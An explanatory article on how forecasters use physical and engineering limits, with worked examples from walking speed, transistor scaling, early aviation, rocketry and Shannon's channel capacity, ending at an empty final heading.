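# Physical limits and engineering limits in technology forecasting

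## What a limit is and how forecasts use one

Technology forecasting means estimating what a technology will be able to do, or what it will cost, at some future date. Most methods extrapolate from past improvement. Few things improve without end, so many forecasters also name a limit, the level at which they expect improvement to stop, and they often take it from physics. Some of these limits have held for decades, many have been exceeded, and forecasters have overlooked a few others that turned out to matter.

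A law of nature rarely gives a speed, a size or a date for a particular machine. To get a number from the law, a forecaster has to make assumptions about the machine's material, shape and temperature, and about what people will pay for it. The stated limit is only as reliable as the weakest of these assumptions.

Walking, for example, has a top speed set by gravity and leg length. A walker's body swings over the standing leg like an upside-down pendulum, along an arc whose radius is the leg's length, L. Keeping a body of mass m on that arc at speed v takes an inward force of mv²/L, and only the walker's weight, mg, supplies it. Once mv²/L exceeds mg, the body takes off and walking becomes impossible, according to *Human Locomotion in Hypogravity*. The mass cancels, which leaves a top speed of √(gL). For a leg of 0.9 metres, this is about 3 metres per second, or a little over 10 km/h.

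The law here is Newton's mechanics, which nobody doubts at these speeds. The 10 km/h limit also depends on three assumptions. The first is Earth's gravity. On the Moon, with a sixth of the gravity, the same formula gives a little over 4 km/h. The second is a certain kind of body. The usual model, which *Vaulting mechanics successfully predict decrease in walk–run transition speed with incline* describes as reductionist, has a single point of mass vaulting over a stiff, weightless leg of constant length. The third is that the person keeps a foot on the ground. People can go faster by dropping this last assumption and running. A bypass is an improvement of this kind, which gets past a stated limit by dropping an assumption while the law stays intact.

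A physical limit, such as the speed of light, is a bound that follows from a well-tested law of nature and holds for any device. An engineering limit holds only for a given design, material, process, budget or state of skill. The walking limit is an engineering limit, even though its formula comes from mechanics, because it applies to only one way of moving. The definition includes budgets because money often runs out before a technology reaches a physical limit. Huebner (2005) notes that the laws of physics rule out a perpetual motion machine, whereas a canal across the continental United States is physically possible but makes no economic sense. Huebner expected technology to reach its economic limit first.

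Headroom is the ratio between a limit and the best performance achieved so far. *Gait Transitions in Human Infants* gives 1.9 to 2.35 metres per second as the speed at which adults switch from walking to running. If those speeds count as the best ordinary walking, the headroom under the limit of 3 metres per second is between 1.3 and 1.6. A limit is tight when it is this close to what people can do or build, and loose when it is too far off to constrain anything for now. The speed of light is a loose limit for a sprinter running at 10 metres per second, with a headroom of about 30 million.

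Adults switch from walking to running before they have to. Researchers disagree about whether mechanics or the energy used in fast walking contributes more to the switch. A technology can also level off below its limit because the next improvement costs more than it is worth, so a plateau is weak evidence of where the limit is.

### Five levels of limit

Computing has a finer classification. In the early 1980s, the electrical engineer James Meindl, in *Ultra Large Scale Integration and Beyond*, tried to project how small transistors, the electrical switches on a silicon chip, could become and how many would fit on one chip. He sorted the limits into five levels: fundamental, material, device, circuit and system. Each level is also subject to the limits of all the levels before it, so system limits are the ones that ultimately constrain the chip, although Meindl found them the most "nebulous".

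The US National Research Council's *Energy-Efficient Technologies for the Dismounted Soldier* (1997) quantified the five levels. The first row below uses kT, Boltzmann's constant times the absolute temperature, which is the scale of random thermal energy and is about 4.1 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature.

| Level | What the limit depends on | Example, as of 1997 |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamental | Laws of nature | A switching operation needs about 2 to 4 kT, or 0.05 to 0.1 electronvolts at room temperature, to stand out from thermal noise |
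| Material | The substance | An electron takes about 0.33 trillionths of a second to cross a cube of silicon just thick enough to withstand one volt |
| Device | The shape and dimensions of a component | The channel of an ordinary transistor cannot be much shorter than 100 nanometres |
| Circuit | How components work together | A logic gate needs a supply of at least 50 to 100 millivolts to keep its zeros and ones apart |
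| System | Architecture, packaging and use | A chip 4.54 cm square, in a package that removes 50 watts per square centimetre, can give off about 1,030 watts |

Limits further down the table depend on more assumptions. Meindl, Jeffrey Davis and Qiang Chen later found that the fundamental limit on switching energy depends on only one variable, absolute temperature. A SpaceNews report on that work calls the limits further down the table "much less absolute", because they depend on assumptions about how devices, circuits and systems operate.

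The device row shows how much such a number can change even though the laws of nature stay the same. Meindl's early paper put the shortest transistor channel for the most favourable kind of logic gate at about 200 nanometres, with conservative design margins. By 1997 the figure for an ordinary transistor was 100 nanometres. The National Research Council added that a different distribution of impurities in the silicon would reduce it to 50, and that a transistor with two gates, which nobody yet knew how to manufacture, might reach 25.

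The choice of level also matters for any single quantity. For the energy of one switching operation, the fundamental limit is at most 0.1 electronvolts. At a supply of one volt, the material limit for silicon is about 10 electronvolts, and the circuit limit for a chip with 100-nanometre features is about 40,000. Two forecasters could therefore each say that physics sets the minimum energy and differ on its value by a factor of more than 100,000.

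### Which limits are tight

About thirty years after Meindl's early paper, Igor Markov (2014), in *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation*, used the same five levels as the rows of a large table of known limits to computing. Markov then asked which limits were tight, meaning that they obstruct the long-term improvement of something that matters. He concluded that reasonably tight limits are rare, that engineers can often circumvent the engineering limits of technologies already in use, and that first-principles limits on energy and power are mostly very loose.

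Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, shows how loose a physical limit can be. According to Markov, the bound that the physicist Seth Lloyd derived from the basic constants of nature would let the doubling continue for another 150 years. Lawrence Krauss and Glenn Starkman's bound on the total computation open to any civilisation in an expanding universe would allow 600 years. In its own roadmap, the semiconductor industry gave the doubling 10 to 20 years, for technological and economic reasons. A forecaster can do little with a 600-year bound except set it aside. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) cites that figure and judges it too distant to affect its timelines for advanced AI.

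The tight limit that Markov singles out, published by David Fisher in 1988, concerns parallel computing, in which many processors share one job. Signals travel at a finite speed, so in t steps a result can draw only on processors within a distance proportional to t. Processors take up space, so in three dimensions at most about t³ of them fit within that distance. Each has done at most t steps of work, so the total work behind the result cannot exceed about t⁴. A job that takes one processor T steps therefore needs at least about T^(1/4) steps however many processors share it, or T^(1/3) if they all lie on a flat surface. For a job of a trillion steps, that minimum is on the order of 1,000 steps in three dimensions and 10,000 in two. The bound ignores constant factors, but it assumes almost nothing about the machine, and Markov thinks it captures a real bottleneck, since communication already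 slows many parallel programs.

Fisher's bound is tight partly because light is slow on the scale of a chip. The National Research Council noted in 1997 that pulses on the best long wires were approaching half the speed of light in empty space, which left headroom of about a factor of two. Switching energy in the same chips was still orders of magnitude above its fundamental limit. Because a fundamental limit can be close to current performance or far from it, headroom has to be calculated separately for each quantity.

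Markov's generalisation calls for some caution because it covers only computing and rests on examples rather than a count. The examples are also subject to a selection effect, since a limit that engineers got round makes a good story, while one that closed off a line of research may leave no record. The review's practical advice depends less on how often limits have been circumvented. When a limit does obstruct progress, Markov writes, "understanding its assumptions is a key to circumventing it."

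### Ceilings and end dates

A limit can enter a forecast as the ceiling of an S-curve, a path of improvement that starts slowly, speeds up and then flattens. The management writer Richard Foster popularised this use in his 1986 book *Innovation: The Attacker's Advantage*, with the sailing ship as his example. As Henderson (1994) summarises the argument in *Of Life Cycles Real and Imaginary*, there are fundamental limits to how efficiently sails can turn wind power into motion, and these cap a ship's speed however much shipbuilders refine the design. Other writers took up such ideas as forecasting aids, and Henderson cites van Wyk (1985) as an instance.

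The sailing ship example has the same structure as the walker example. Physics determines how much power the wind carries through each square metre of sail. Calculating a top speed from that power requires the sail area, the hull's drag and the wind's strength, which vary with the ship and the day.

In the mathematics the ceiling is an explicit number. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of methods for extrapolating trends, names the logistic and the Gompertz as the two S-curves that forecasters use most. With Y for performance, t for time and L for the upper limit, they are:

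- Logistic: Y = L / (1 + a·e^(−bt))
- Gompertz: Y = L·e^(−a·e^(−bt))

The constants a and b set the position and shape of the curve. Differentiating the logistic curve gives a proportional growth rate of b × (1 − 1/headroom). This is 99 per cent of the initial rate at a headroom of 100, 90 per cent at 10 and 50 per cent at 2. On the Gompertz curve the proportional growth rate is b × ln(headroom), which halves as headroom falls from 100 to 10. The two standard curves therefore differ in how early a ceiling slows growth. On the logistic curve, the early data contain almost no trace of the ceiling, so it is hard to estimate from them.

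Foster's version of the curve has research effort on the horizontal axis instead of time. Even people who teach the S-curve have limited confidence in it as a predictor. In *Technology Dynamics*, an MIT lecture, Murray (2008) presents physical limits as the ceiling but warns that the curve "is not a magic forecasting tool". Henderson objects more strongly that people in mature industries mistake current performance for an absolute limit, and Clayton Christensen's evidence from disk drives also counts against S-curve ceilings. Forecasters still build ceilings into their models. In *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, growth in hardware and software efficiency slows as each nears its theoretical maximum, and users can enter their own estimates of those maxima.

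The alternative is to let an exponential trend run at full speed and ask when it hits the limit. Exponential growth usually cannot last, as the textbook *Forecasting and Management of Technology* remarks, though it counts Moore's law as an important exception so far. Suppose performance doubles every D years. After t years it has grown by a factor of 2^(t/D), and it reaches the limit when that factor equals the headroom. Taking logarithms to base 2 gives

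years left = doubling time × log₂(headroom).

Suppose a sensor's resolution doubles every two years and a forecaster estimates its ceiling at 1,000 times today's best. The base-2 logarithm of 1,000 is almost exactly 10, so the trend has about ten doublings left, or 20 years. If the true ceiling is 10,000 times today's best, the trend has another log₂(10), or 3.3, doublings left and ends less than seven years later. If the true ceiling is a tenth of the estimate, the trend ends earlier by the same amount. An error in the doubling time can easily shift the date more. If resolution really doubles every three years, the trend takes 30 years to reach the original ceiling. The ceiling estimate would have to be off by a factor of about 32 to cause the same ten-year shift.

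The formula can also convert the time until a limit is reached into headroom. At one doubling every two years, the 600 years that Krauss and Starkman allow Moore's law amount to 300 doublings, or a headroom of about 10⁹⁰. Lloyd's 150 years amount to 75 doublings, or about 10²³. The two headrooms differ by a factor of more than 10⁶⁷, but the times differ only by a factor of four. The roadmap's 10 to 20 years correspond to a headroom of between 32 and 1,000.

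A tenfold error in the ceiling always moves the date by 3.3 doubling times, but how much that matters depends on how many doublings remain. If 300 remain, the error is negligible. If the forecaster believes that only a tenfold improvement remains, a ceiling ten times higher doubles the time left, and one ten times lower means that the trend has already run out. An accurate estimate of the ceiling therefore matters most when the limit is close. Even with the right ceiling, the date is only the latest the trend could end, because the calculation assumes that improvement continues at full pace until it reaches the limit, whereas on an S-curve it slows earlier.

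### Two ways to be wrong

If a forecaster wrongly predicts that a technology will stop improving, people who believe the forecast may abandon it with years of improvement left, or invest too early in a successor. The successor can struggle if the older technology keeps improving. Henderson cites work by James Utterback and Linsu Kim on how improvements in the quality and efficiency of gas lighting nearly bankrupted Thomas Edison's young electric company.

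The opposite error is to miss a ceiling and forecast progress beyond a real limit. This harms everyone who planned around performance that never arrived, from the firm that designed a product for it to the buyer who waited. Overlooking a limit can also make a forecast's date too early, even if progress doesn't stop entirely. A 2004 roadmap forecast 50 physical qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, by 2012. Markov attributes such optimism to assuming solutions long before anyone had developed and validated them, and to overlooking important limits. A false ceiling is disproved as soon as somebody builds the better device, but a missed one may at first show only as a series of late products, which forecasters can keep calling delays.

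## Aeroplanes and rockets: correct laws, wrong assumptions

Between 1901 and 1908 Simon Newcomb, one of the most eminent American astronomers of the time, wrote several essays doubting that heavier-than-air machines would ever be useful for travel. Writers on forecasting now use his argument as the standard example of a false ceiling, and his mistake is instructive because the law he relied on is correct.

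Newcomb set out the argument in *Is the Airship Coming?* (*McClure's Magazine*, September 1901). He returned to it in the *Independent* on 22 October 1903, soon after Samuel Langley of the Smithsonian Institution failed to launch a piloted machine and eight weeks before Wilbur and Orville Wright flew. The fullest version is the last chapter of a 1906 book, available from Project Gutenberg as *Side-lights on Astronomy and Kindred Fields*.

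### The square-cube law

Under the square-cube law, if every dimension of an object doubles, its surface area grows fourfold and its volume eightfold. An aircraft built to the same design at twice the dimensions therefore weighs eight times as much but has only four times the wing area.

Newcomb imagined an inventor whose flying machine fits into a watch-case and can carry a button. He estimated that a machine twice the size might carry two or three buttons but never more than four, and asked how many such enlargements it would take before the machine could not lift itself. If the small machine weighs m and the button weighs b, then at n times the size the wings support n²(m + b) and the machine weighs n³m, so nothing is left for a load once n = 1 + b/m. The doubled machine can carry two buttons if m is half of b, and three if m is a quarter of b. By his estimates, then, the machine could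 no longer carry a load at three to five times its original size, when it would still be only as big as a toy.

This calculation holds the speed constant. Lift is proportional to wing area times the square of the speed, so the same wing can support more weight if it moves faster. Doubling the dimensions doubles the wing loading, which is the weight on each square metre of wing, so the larger machine has to fly √2, or about 1.41, times as fast to stay up. Newcomb knew that speed mattered, because earlier in the same chapter he wrote that a plane ten feet square could carry a man at no more than a few hundred feet per second.

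The square-cube law therefore sets no maximum size, but it makes larger machines harder to power. If the ratio of lift to drag stays the same, the power needed is proportional to weight times speed, and doubling the dimensions multiplies it by 8 × 1.41, or about 11. Newcomb estimated that doubling an engine's dimensions would multiply its power by between four and eight, so the larger machine needs an engine with at least 1.41 times as much power for its weight. Whether a person could fly in 1903 depended on how good engines were, how light a wing could be, and whether a pilot could land at the speed required.

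### What the Wrights did about it

The Wrights' 1903 aircraft had about 47 square metres of wing, weighed about 340 kilograms with its pilot, and flew at an airspeed of about 50 km/h.

In 1901 Newcomb thought that carrying a man would take a new metal. He required a sheet 20 metres square and a millimetre thick to be as stiff as a board and weigh no more than a ton. Those figures imply a density slightly below that of aluminium, so the hard part was the stiffness. The Wrights got stiffness from the structure of their wings, stretching cotton cloth over wooden ribs and bracing two wings, one above the other, with struts and wires, as in a bridge truss. Their wings also had less than an eighth of the area of Newcomb's sheet.

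Newcomb considered steam and electricity as sources of power, but the Wrights built a petrol engine that gave about 12 horsepower and weighed about 80 kilograms. Petrol engines had already flown on balloons. In a 1904 article reprinted by Today in Science History, the engineer Octave Chanute recalled that Alberto Santos-Dumont had fitted airships with them and won a prize in Paris in 1901.

Newcomb's most vivid objection was about landing. Futility Closet's *Second Thoughts* (2024) reproduces a passage from the *Independent* in which he pictured a pilot moving at several hundred feet per second who must keep up his speed or fall "a dead mass". Newcomb conceded that the pilot could tilt the wing more steeply, but said this would increase the resistance. Aeroplanes do land this way, because a steeper wing supports the same weight at a lower speed and the resistance slows the machine down. The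 Wrights' aircraft, with its large, lightly loaded wings, also flew at only about 45 feet per second, and into a stiff wind, so it landed on the sand at about the pace of a runner.

Glider pilots had been landing for years by then. Chanute wrote in *Chanute Experiments* that they balanced by moving their feet, and that small movements were enough "except when alighting". The Wrights had made hundreds of glides in 1902. Their longest powered flight still ended in a hard landing that damaged the elevator, so landing was still difficult, but practice could improve it.

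Newcomb also objected that no mechanism could give a wing the flexibility of a bird's. But the Wrights' pilot lay in a cradle and shifted his hips to pull wires that twisted the wings.

### What Newcomb did and did not rule out

In a 1901 essay, Newcomb refused to give a yes or no answer on whether invention alone could produce an airship. But by the end he concluded that a vehicle able to carry one man "from place to place at pleasure" required "some new metal or some new force".

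Newcomb's most quoted sentence comes from the end of the 1906 chapter, where he wrote that no combination of known substances, machinery and forces could make a practicable machine in which people would "fly long distances through the air", and that the demonstration of this "seems to the writer" as complete as any in physics. In the Project Gutenberg text, he qualifies this claim in several ways. He applied the square-cube law only to machines "on the same model throughout", because Alexander Graham Bell had pointed out that an inventor could change the model, in effect combining many small machines. He excluded airships, whose lift grows with their volume, and he thought rotating wings were the most promising route if a flying machine was possible at all.

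Newcomb also allowed for new discoveries. In the 1903 wording, given in Today in Science History's *Simon Newcomb Quotes*, he thought it "quite likely" that people in the twentieth century would discover natural forces that let them fly between continents. In the book, three years later, he called this only "not impossible".

Even with these exceptions, Newcomb was wrong. The Wrights' best flight of December 1903 was not long, at 852 feet, but in October 1905 they flew 24 miles without any new metal or force. Newcomb's book containing the sentence came out the following year.

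By 1908 Newcomb accepted that people could fly but denied that it would matter much. *The Limits of Flight* (1908), an account of his latest article published in the New Zealand newspaper *The Dominion*, reports that he expected aeroplanes to be useless in commerce and war. He still assumed that aeroplanes would need larger wings to carry more, and that the wings would soon reach "a practically unmanageable area". Airliners carry more mainly by flying faster. A fully loaded Boeing 747 carries roughly 100 times as much weight per unit of wing area as the Wrights' aircraft, so it needs about ten times the speed in air of the same density. It lands at about 250 feet per second, close to the speed Newcomb feared, with the help of flaps, wheels, brakes and a long runway.

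Later writers overstated Simon Newcomb's claim. In 1911, Scientific American's *Atwood and his St. Louis-New York Flight* reported that he had branded the aeroplane "a mechanical absurdity", and changed his "seems to the writer" to "I consider". Another popular quotation has him calling such flight "utterly impossible", or nearly so. According to Today in Science History, people always repeat it without a source.

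The science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke collected failed predictions of this kind in *Profiles of the Future* (1962). One chapter, reprinted in Fabius Maximus' *Arthur C. Clarke warns us about bold confident predictions* (2017), quotes another astronomer, William Pickering, who reasoned that power rises as the cube of speed, so an aeroplane that reached 40 miles an hour on 30 horsepower would need 470 horsepower to reach 100. This rule is correct for an aircraft whose shape never changes, and at 400 miles an hour it gives 30,000 horsepower. The Supermarine S.6B, a streamlined racing seaplane, passed that speed in 1931 on roughly 2,500 horsepower.

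### Bickerton and the rocket equation

Clarke's chapter also contains A. W. Bickerton's 1926 argument against reaching the Moon. Darling's *Bickerton, Alexander William (1842–1929)* calls him a "somewhat eccentric New Zealand astronomer". Bickerton calculated that an object leaving Earth at 7 miles per second has 15,180 calories of energy per gram, while nitroglycerine yields less than 1,500. The explosive therefore had only a tenth of the energy it needed to escape, "even had the explosive nothing to carry", and he judged the proposal basically impossible.

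Bickerton's figures are right. A gram moving at the escape speed of 11.2 km/s has a kinetic energy of about 15 kilocalories. The mistake, as Clarke points out, is to assume that the fuel has to escape too. It can burn close to Earth and transfer its energy to the payload. An editorial note in Fabius Maximus adds that Bickerton was discussing a cannon. A cannon's explosive also stays behind, but the gases that push the shell have to move as fast as the shell does.

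A rocket carries its fuel along and throws it out backwards a little at a time. Suppose a rocket of mass m expels a small mass dm at speed vₑ relative to itself. Because momentum is conserved, the rocket gains a speed dv given by m·dv = vₑ·dm. Adding up these steps from the starting mass m₀ to the final mass m₁ gives the rocket equation:

v = vₑ × ln(m₀/m₁), or equivalently m₀/m₁ = e^(v/vₑ).

The final speed can exceed the exhaust speed, provided that the mass ratio m₀/m₁ is large enough. For a final speed of 11.2 km/s, with no allowance for air resistance or for gravity during the burn, the ratios are:

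| Exhaust | Exhaust speed (km/s) | Mass ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Nitroglycerine, half its energy used | 2.5 | 87 |
| A typical good chemical rocket | 3.0 | 42 |
| Nitroglycerine, all its energy used | 3.5 | 24 |
| A good hydrogen-oxygen engine | 4.4 | 13 |

In *A Method of Reaching Extreme Altitudes*, Goddard (1919) assumed an efficiency of 50 per cent for smokeless powder in his early calculations, and the first row uses that figure. Bickerton's tenfold shortage of energy then corresponds to a mass ratio of 24 for a perfect engine and 87 for a more realistic one. Clarke's correction, at least ten pounds of nitroglycerine for each pound of payload, is only a lower bound. Even the perfect engine would need about 23 pounds, because the exhaust carries off much of the energy.

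Tanks and engines further increase the starting mass a rocket needs. If they make up a tenth of its mass before any payload is added, its mass ratio cannot exceed 10, and at an exhaust speed of 3 km/s it cannot go faster than 6.9 km/s. A rocket can exceed this limit by dropping its empty tanks. Three stages with the same proportion of tanks and engines, each contributing a third of the speed, could accelerate a payload to 11.2 km/s from a starting mass about 110 times the payload's. In 1959, 33 years after Bickerton's paper, a Soviet rocket burned several hundred tons of kerosene and liquid oxygen to deliver a half-ton payload to the Moon.

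### Campbell's million tons

J. W. Campbell, an astronomer at the University of Alberta, worked through the mathematics of rockets. In the *Philosophical Magazine* of January 1941 he concluded that bringing one pound back from a trip to the Moon would take a million tons at launch, a ratio of about two billion to one. Clarke found no fault with the mathematics, but estimated that the technology of 1962 would need very roughly a ton per pound, or 2,000 to one. Apollo 11 weighed about 600 times as much at launch as the capsule that came back.

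Campbell's assumptions produced the difference. According to Clarke's text, as reproduced by Fabius Maximus, Campbell chose a path that wasted energy and an acceleration so low that the rocket would burn most of its fuel holding itself up against gravity. Near the ground, a rocket thrusting vertically loses 9.8 metres per second of potential speed to gravity every second. Ten extra minutes of this lose almost 6 km/s, and making up that loss with an exhaust speed of 3 km/s multiplies the launch mass by seven.

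Because the speed is in the exponent, an error in it produces a much larger error in the launch mass. The natural logarithm of Campbell's ratio is about 21 and that of Clarke's is about 7.6. If the speed requirement accounted for the whole gap, Campbell's launch mass would be a million times too large because he overstated the speed by a factor of less than three.

Better assumptions were already in print. Replying to critics in Scientific American in 1921, Goddard explained that he had chosen the rocket's speed at each point of the climb to minimise the launch mass, given air resistance and gravity. *Rocket Ship Plans*, a 1938 newspaper report, described a British proposal for a 5,000-ton Moon ship with a 20-ton cabin and three successive charges of fuel. Its ratio of total mass to cabin mass, 250 to one, was optimistic but far closer to Apollo's than Campbell's was.

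### Does Clarke's diagnosis explain the errors?

Clarke divided failed predictions into two kinds. In a failure of nerve, the forecaster has all the relevant facts but cannot accept what they imply. In a failure of imagination, the forecaster reasons correctly from the known facts, but other, decisive facts are still undiscovered (Clarke's chapter on this is reprinted in Fabius Maximus' *Arthur C. Clarke*, 2017). Auguste Comte made this second mistake in 1835, when he wrote that nobody would ever know what the stars are made of. The spectroscope later made it possible to find out. Ernest Rutherford made it too when he mocked the idea of atomic power before anyone had discovered fission.

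The term "failure of nerve", which Clarke applies to Newcomb, Bickerton and Campbell, fits them poorly. Clarke himself says that Newcomb did not understand aerodynamics, which is different from understanding it and refusing to accept what it implied. Bickerton made a slip in reasoning, and Campbell, in Clarke's words, went wrong in "merely his initial assumptions". Attributing Campbell's error to his assumptions is much more useful than attributing it to a lack of courage, because a reader in 1941 could have checked the assumptions against Goddard's paper.

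A lack of nerve does not seem to explain Newcomb's mistake about aeroplanes, because it does not distinguish his bad predictions from his good ones. In the same chapter, he dismissed the idea of a balloon held up by a vacuum because no known substance could withstand the pressure of the air outside. He was just as confident and again reasoned from known materials, and more than a century later vacuum balloons are still not used for travel.

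The diagnosis better fits people who kept their opinion as the evidence changed. Richard Woolley dismissed space travel as impracticable in a 1936 review in *Nature*. Missing facts do not easily explain why he called it "utter bilge" twenty years later, after the German V-2 had shown what large rockets could do. The first satellite was launched the following year.

In Clarke's largest example, Lord Cherwell, Winston Churchill's scientific adviser, correctly calculated in May 1945 that a very long-range rocket would have to be more than 90 per cent fuel and could carry very little. He let his listeners conclude that such a rocket was impracticable, which was reasonable on the assumption that warheads held ordinary explosives. The limit on payload did not change, but a few months later a five-ton atomic bomb made the payload valuable enough to justify the cost of a 200-ton rocket, which Soviet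 engineers went on to build.

Clarke's two categories can be used to tell, afterwards, whether anyone could have avoided the error with the knowledge of the time. They are of little help beforehand, since nobody can list the facts still undiscovered. Clarke's first law has a similar weakness. It holds that a distinguished but elderly scientist is "almost certainly right" to call something possible and "very probably wrong" to call it impossible. Because the law depends on who makes the claim rather than on the argument, it would have favoured the vacuum balloon. Clarke also based it on failures famous enough to be remembered.

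### The limit on chemical rockets

Bickerton was right that chemical fuels hold little energy for their weight, and this limits the speed of the exhaust. Burning hydrogen and oxygen to steam releases about 13.4 million joules per kilogram of the mixture. If all of that energy became motion of the exhaust, its speed would be √(2 × 13.4 million) metres per second, or about 5.2 km/s. Conservation of energy rules out anything faster from that reaction, whatever the engine. The best hydrogen engines already reach about 4.5 km/s, so their exhaust speed could increase by a factor of only about 1.15.

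Other chemical propellants raise exhaust velocity only a little. In the 1960s American engineers got about 5.3 km/s from a mixture of lithium, fluorine and hydrogen, which is toxic, corrosive and very hard to handle. Even a perfect hydrogen engine would reduce the mass ratio for escape only from 13 to about 9. Ion thrusters avoid the chemical limit because their energy comes from solar panels instead of the propellant. Their exhaust can reach 30 km/s or more, but their thrust is far too weak to lift a vehicle off the ground.

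## Data transmission: a limit that was reached and held

The best hydrogen engines are within about 15 per cent of the highest exhaust speed their fuel allows. Engineers have come far closer to the limit on sending data through noise, but nobody has exceeded it. Claude Shannon of Bell Telephone Laboratories derived this limit in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948).

### Shannon's formula

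A channel is anything that carries a signal, such as a wire, a fibre or a band of radio frequencies. Its bandwidth, B, is the width of the range of frequencies it carries, in hertz. Noise is the random disturbance added to the signal along the way, for example by the thermal motion of electrons in the receiver. If S is the average power of the signal and N that of the noise, the channel's capacity in bits per second is

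C = B × log₂(1 + S/N).

Error-correcting codes add extra bits so that the receiver can repair mistakes. A good enough code can make errors as rare as desired at any rate below C, but no code can do this at rates above C. *Closing In on the Perfect Code* (Guizzo, 2004) recounts that this result surprised engineers, who had thought that reducing errors always required more power or more repetition.

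The formula has a geometric explanation. Describing a signal of bandwidth B takes 2B numbers per second, so a message of n such numbers is a point in n-dimensional space. Noise moves the point by about √(nN), so the receiver can locate the original only to within a ball of roughly that radius. All the received points lie within about √(n(S + N)) of the centre of the space. For the receiver to tell the messages apart, their balls must hardly overlap, and the number that fit is at most the ratio of the two volumes, (1 + S/N)^(n/2). The base-2 logarithm of this number is the number of bits in the message, n/2 × log₂(1 + S/N). Sending 2B numbers per second therefore gives B × log₂(1 + S/N) bits per second, which is C.

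A code is a choice of where to put the points. The count assumes nothing about that choice, so it covers every possible code, including those nobody has invented. A better code can pack the balls more tightly, but only within the same space. Shannon also showed that a long code picked at random will very probably work at any rate below C, as Costello and Forney (2006) explain in *Channel Coding*.

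### The telephone line

The telephone network carried voice frequencies from about 300 to 3,400 hertz, a bandwidth of 3,100 hertz. Engineers express signal-to-noise ratios in decibels, ten times the base-10 logarithm of the ratio. On a good line the ratio was about 35 decibels, so the signal was about 3,160 times as powerful as the noise. The capacity was therefore about 3,100 × 11.6, or 36,000 bits per second.

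Modems, which send computer data over telephone lines as audible tones, approached this figure within a decade. Costello and Forney trace the international standards from 9,600 bits per second in 1986 to 28,800 in 1994, with a later extension to 33,600, which is 93 per cent of the calculated capacity. The percentage is only a rough guide, because lines differed. Modems using the 1994 standard, V.34, tested each line and used up to about 3,429 hertz where they could. At 35 decibels, that bandwidth has a capacity of almost 40,000 bits per second.

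Some engineers called V.34 the "ultimate modem standard". Four years later, its successor could deliver up to 56,000 bits per second to homes over the same wires.

The faster modems avoided a source of noise that the calculation had included. Inside the telephone network, equipment measured the incoming voice signal 8,000 times a second and rounded each measurement to one of 256 levels, which take eight bits to record. The rounding errors acted as noise, and on a good line they made up most of it. By the 1990s an internet provider could connect to the network digitally and choose the levels itself, so data sent to the customer needed no rounding. The customer's modem only had to work out which level the provider had chosen. Using seven of the eight bits gives 8,000 × 7 = 56,000 bits per second. Data from the customer was still rounded, and its rate stayed at 33,600 bits per second under the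 1998 standard.

Shannon's formula still applied to the wire between the exchange and the home. Sending 56,000 bits per second through 4,000 hertz takes 14 bits per second for each hertz, which requires a signal-to-noise ratio of at least 2¹⁴ − 1, or about 42 decibels. A short copper wire without the rounding noise could provide that.

Digital subscriber lines (DSL) changed the bandwidth instead. The telephone network's filters and converters caused the cut-off at 3,400 hertz. The copper wire itself carried much higher frequencies, though it weakened them more. Telephone companies put new equipment at the exchange end of the wire, ahead of the filters, and the common early form of DSL used frequencies up to about 1.1 million hertz. Even at an average signal-to-noise ratio of 20 decibels, a million hertz of bandwidth has a capacity of about 6.7 million bits per second.

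A forecaster in 1995 who took 36,000 bits per second as the ceiling for home internet access over telephone wires would have been wrong within three years. The figure was an engineering limit on a voice channel with a rounding step, and both technologies bypassed it by changing the channel.

### How close the codes came

Shannon's proof did not provide a practical code. A receiver that decodes a random code has to compare what it received with every possible message, and a block of 1,000 data bits has 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰¹, possible messages. For decades engineers used codes with more structure, which were easier to decode but fell well short of the limit. Guizzo puts the shortfall before 1993 at about 3.5 decibels, so the best codes usually needed more than twice the minimum power.

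Many engineers came to think that this was about as good as practical codes could get. At a 1971 workshop, the coding theorist Ned Weldon gave what became known as the "coding is dead" talk. Irwin Jacobs, who had co-founded a coding company, held up an integrated circuit and replied, "This is the future of coding." By the late 1970s, according to Guizzo, some researchers had concluded that closing the gap was hopeless.

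The pessimists also relied on a figure called the cut-off rate. Burr writes in *Turbo-codes* that people surmised this rate, a few decibels short of Shannon's limit, was the most that practical systems could achieve. MIT News reports that in practical systems it might be only halfway to Shannon's limit. The cut-off rate came from a theorem about sequential decoding, a method whose average workload becomes unmanageable above that rate. Applying it to all practical codes required assuming that no other practical method would do better. That assumption was wrong, and it led people to set the limit too low.

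*Near Shannon Limit Error-Correcting Coding and Decoding* (Berrou, Glavieux and Thitimajshima, 1993) presented turbo codes. The transmitter sends the data with two sets of check bits. One simple encoder calculates the first set from the data in its original order, and another calculates the second set from the same data in scrambled order. The receiver has a decoder for each set. The first decoder estimates how likely each bit is to be a 1 and passes on the information it got from its own check bits. The second uses this to improve its estimates and passes information from its check bits back to the first. The scrambling gives the code some of the randomness in Shannon's proof, while each decoder handles only a simple code. Berrou and colleagues simulated 18 rounds of decoding on blocks of 65,536 bits.

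Many experts assumed the results contained a mistake. Costello and Forney recall comments such as "It can't be true; they must have made a 3 dB error." According to Burr, referees had rejected similar results the year before as too good to be true. Other laboratories confirmed the new results within about a year.

The next advance came from low-density parity-check codes, in which each check covers only a few of the bits. Robert Gallager had invented them in the early 1960s, but they needed more computation than the hardware of the time could handle, and researchers largely forgot them for thirty years. In 2001 Chung, Forney and colleagues optimised the number of checks on each bit in *On the design of low-density parity-check codes*. They simulated one code with blocks of ten million bits and calculated how close to the limit a more complicated one would come if its blocks were infinitely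 long.

| Code | Gap to Shannon's limit (decibels) | Power as a multiple of the minimum | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.8 | 6.0 | Costello and Forney |
| NASA's deep-space standard, 1970s | 2.5 | 1.8 | Costello and Forney |
| Turbo code, 1993, simulated | 0.7 | 1.17 | Berrou and colleagues |
| Parity-check code, 2001, simulated | 0.04 | 1.009 | Chung and colleagues |
| Parity-check code, 2001, calculated | 0.0045 | 1.001 | Chung and colleagues |

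The rows are not strictly comparable, because the codes send different amounts of data per hertz and the simulations use slightly different error rates. But the third column shows the remaining headroom in power, which fell from 80 per cent to less than 1 per cent over about thirty years. Costello and Forney credit both new kinds of code and computing hardware that was about a million times faster in 2006 than in 1971.

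### Why the limit was reliable

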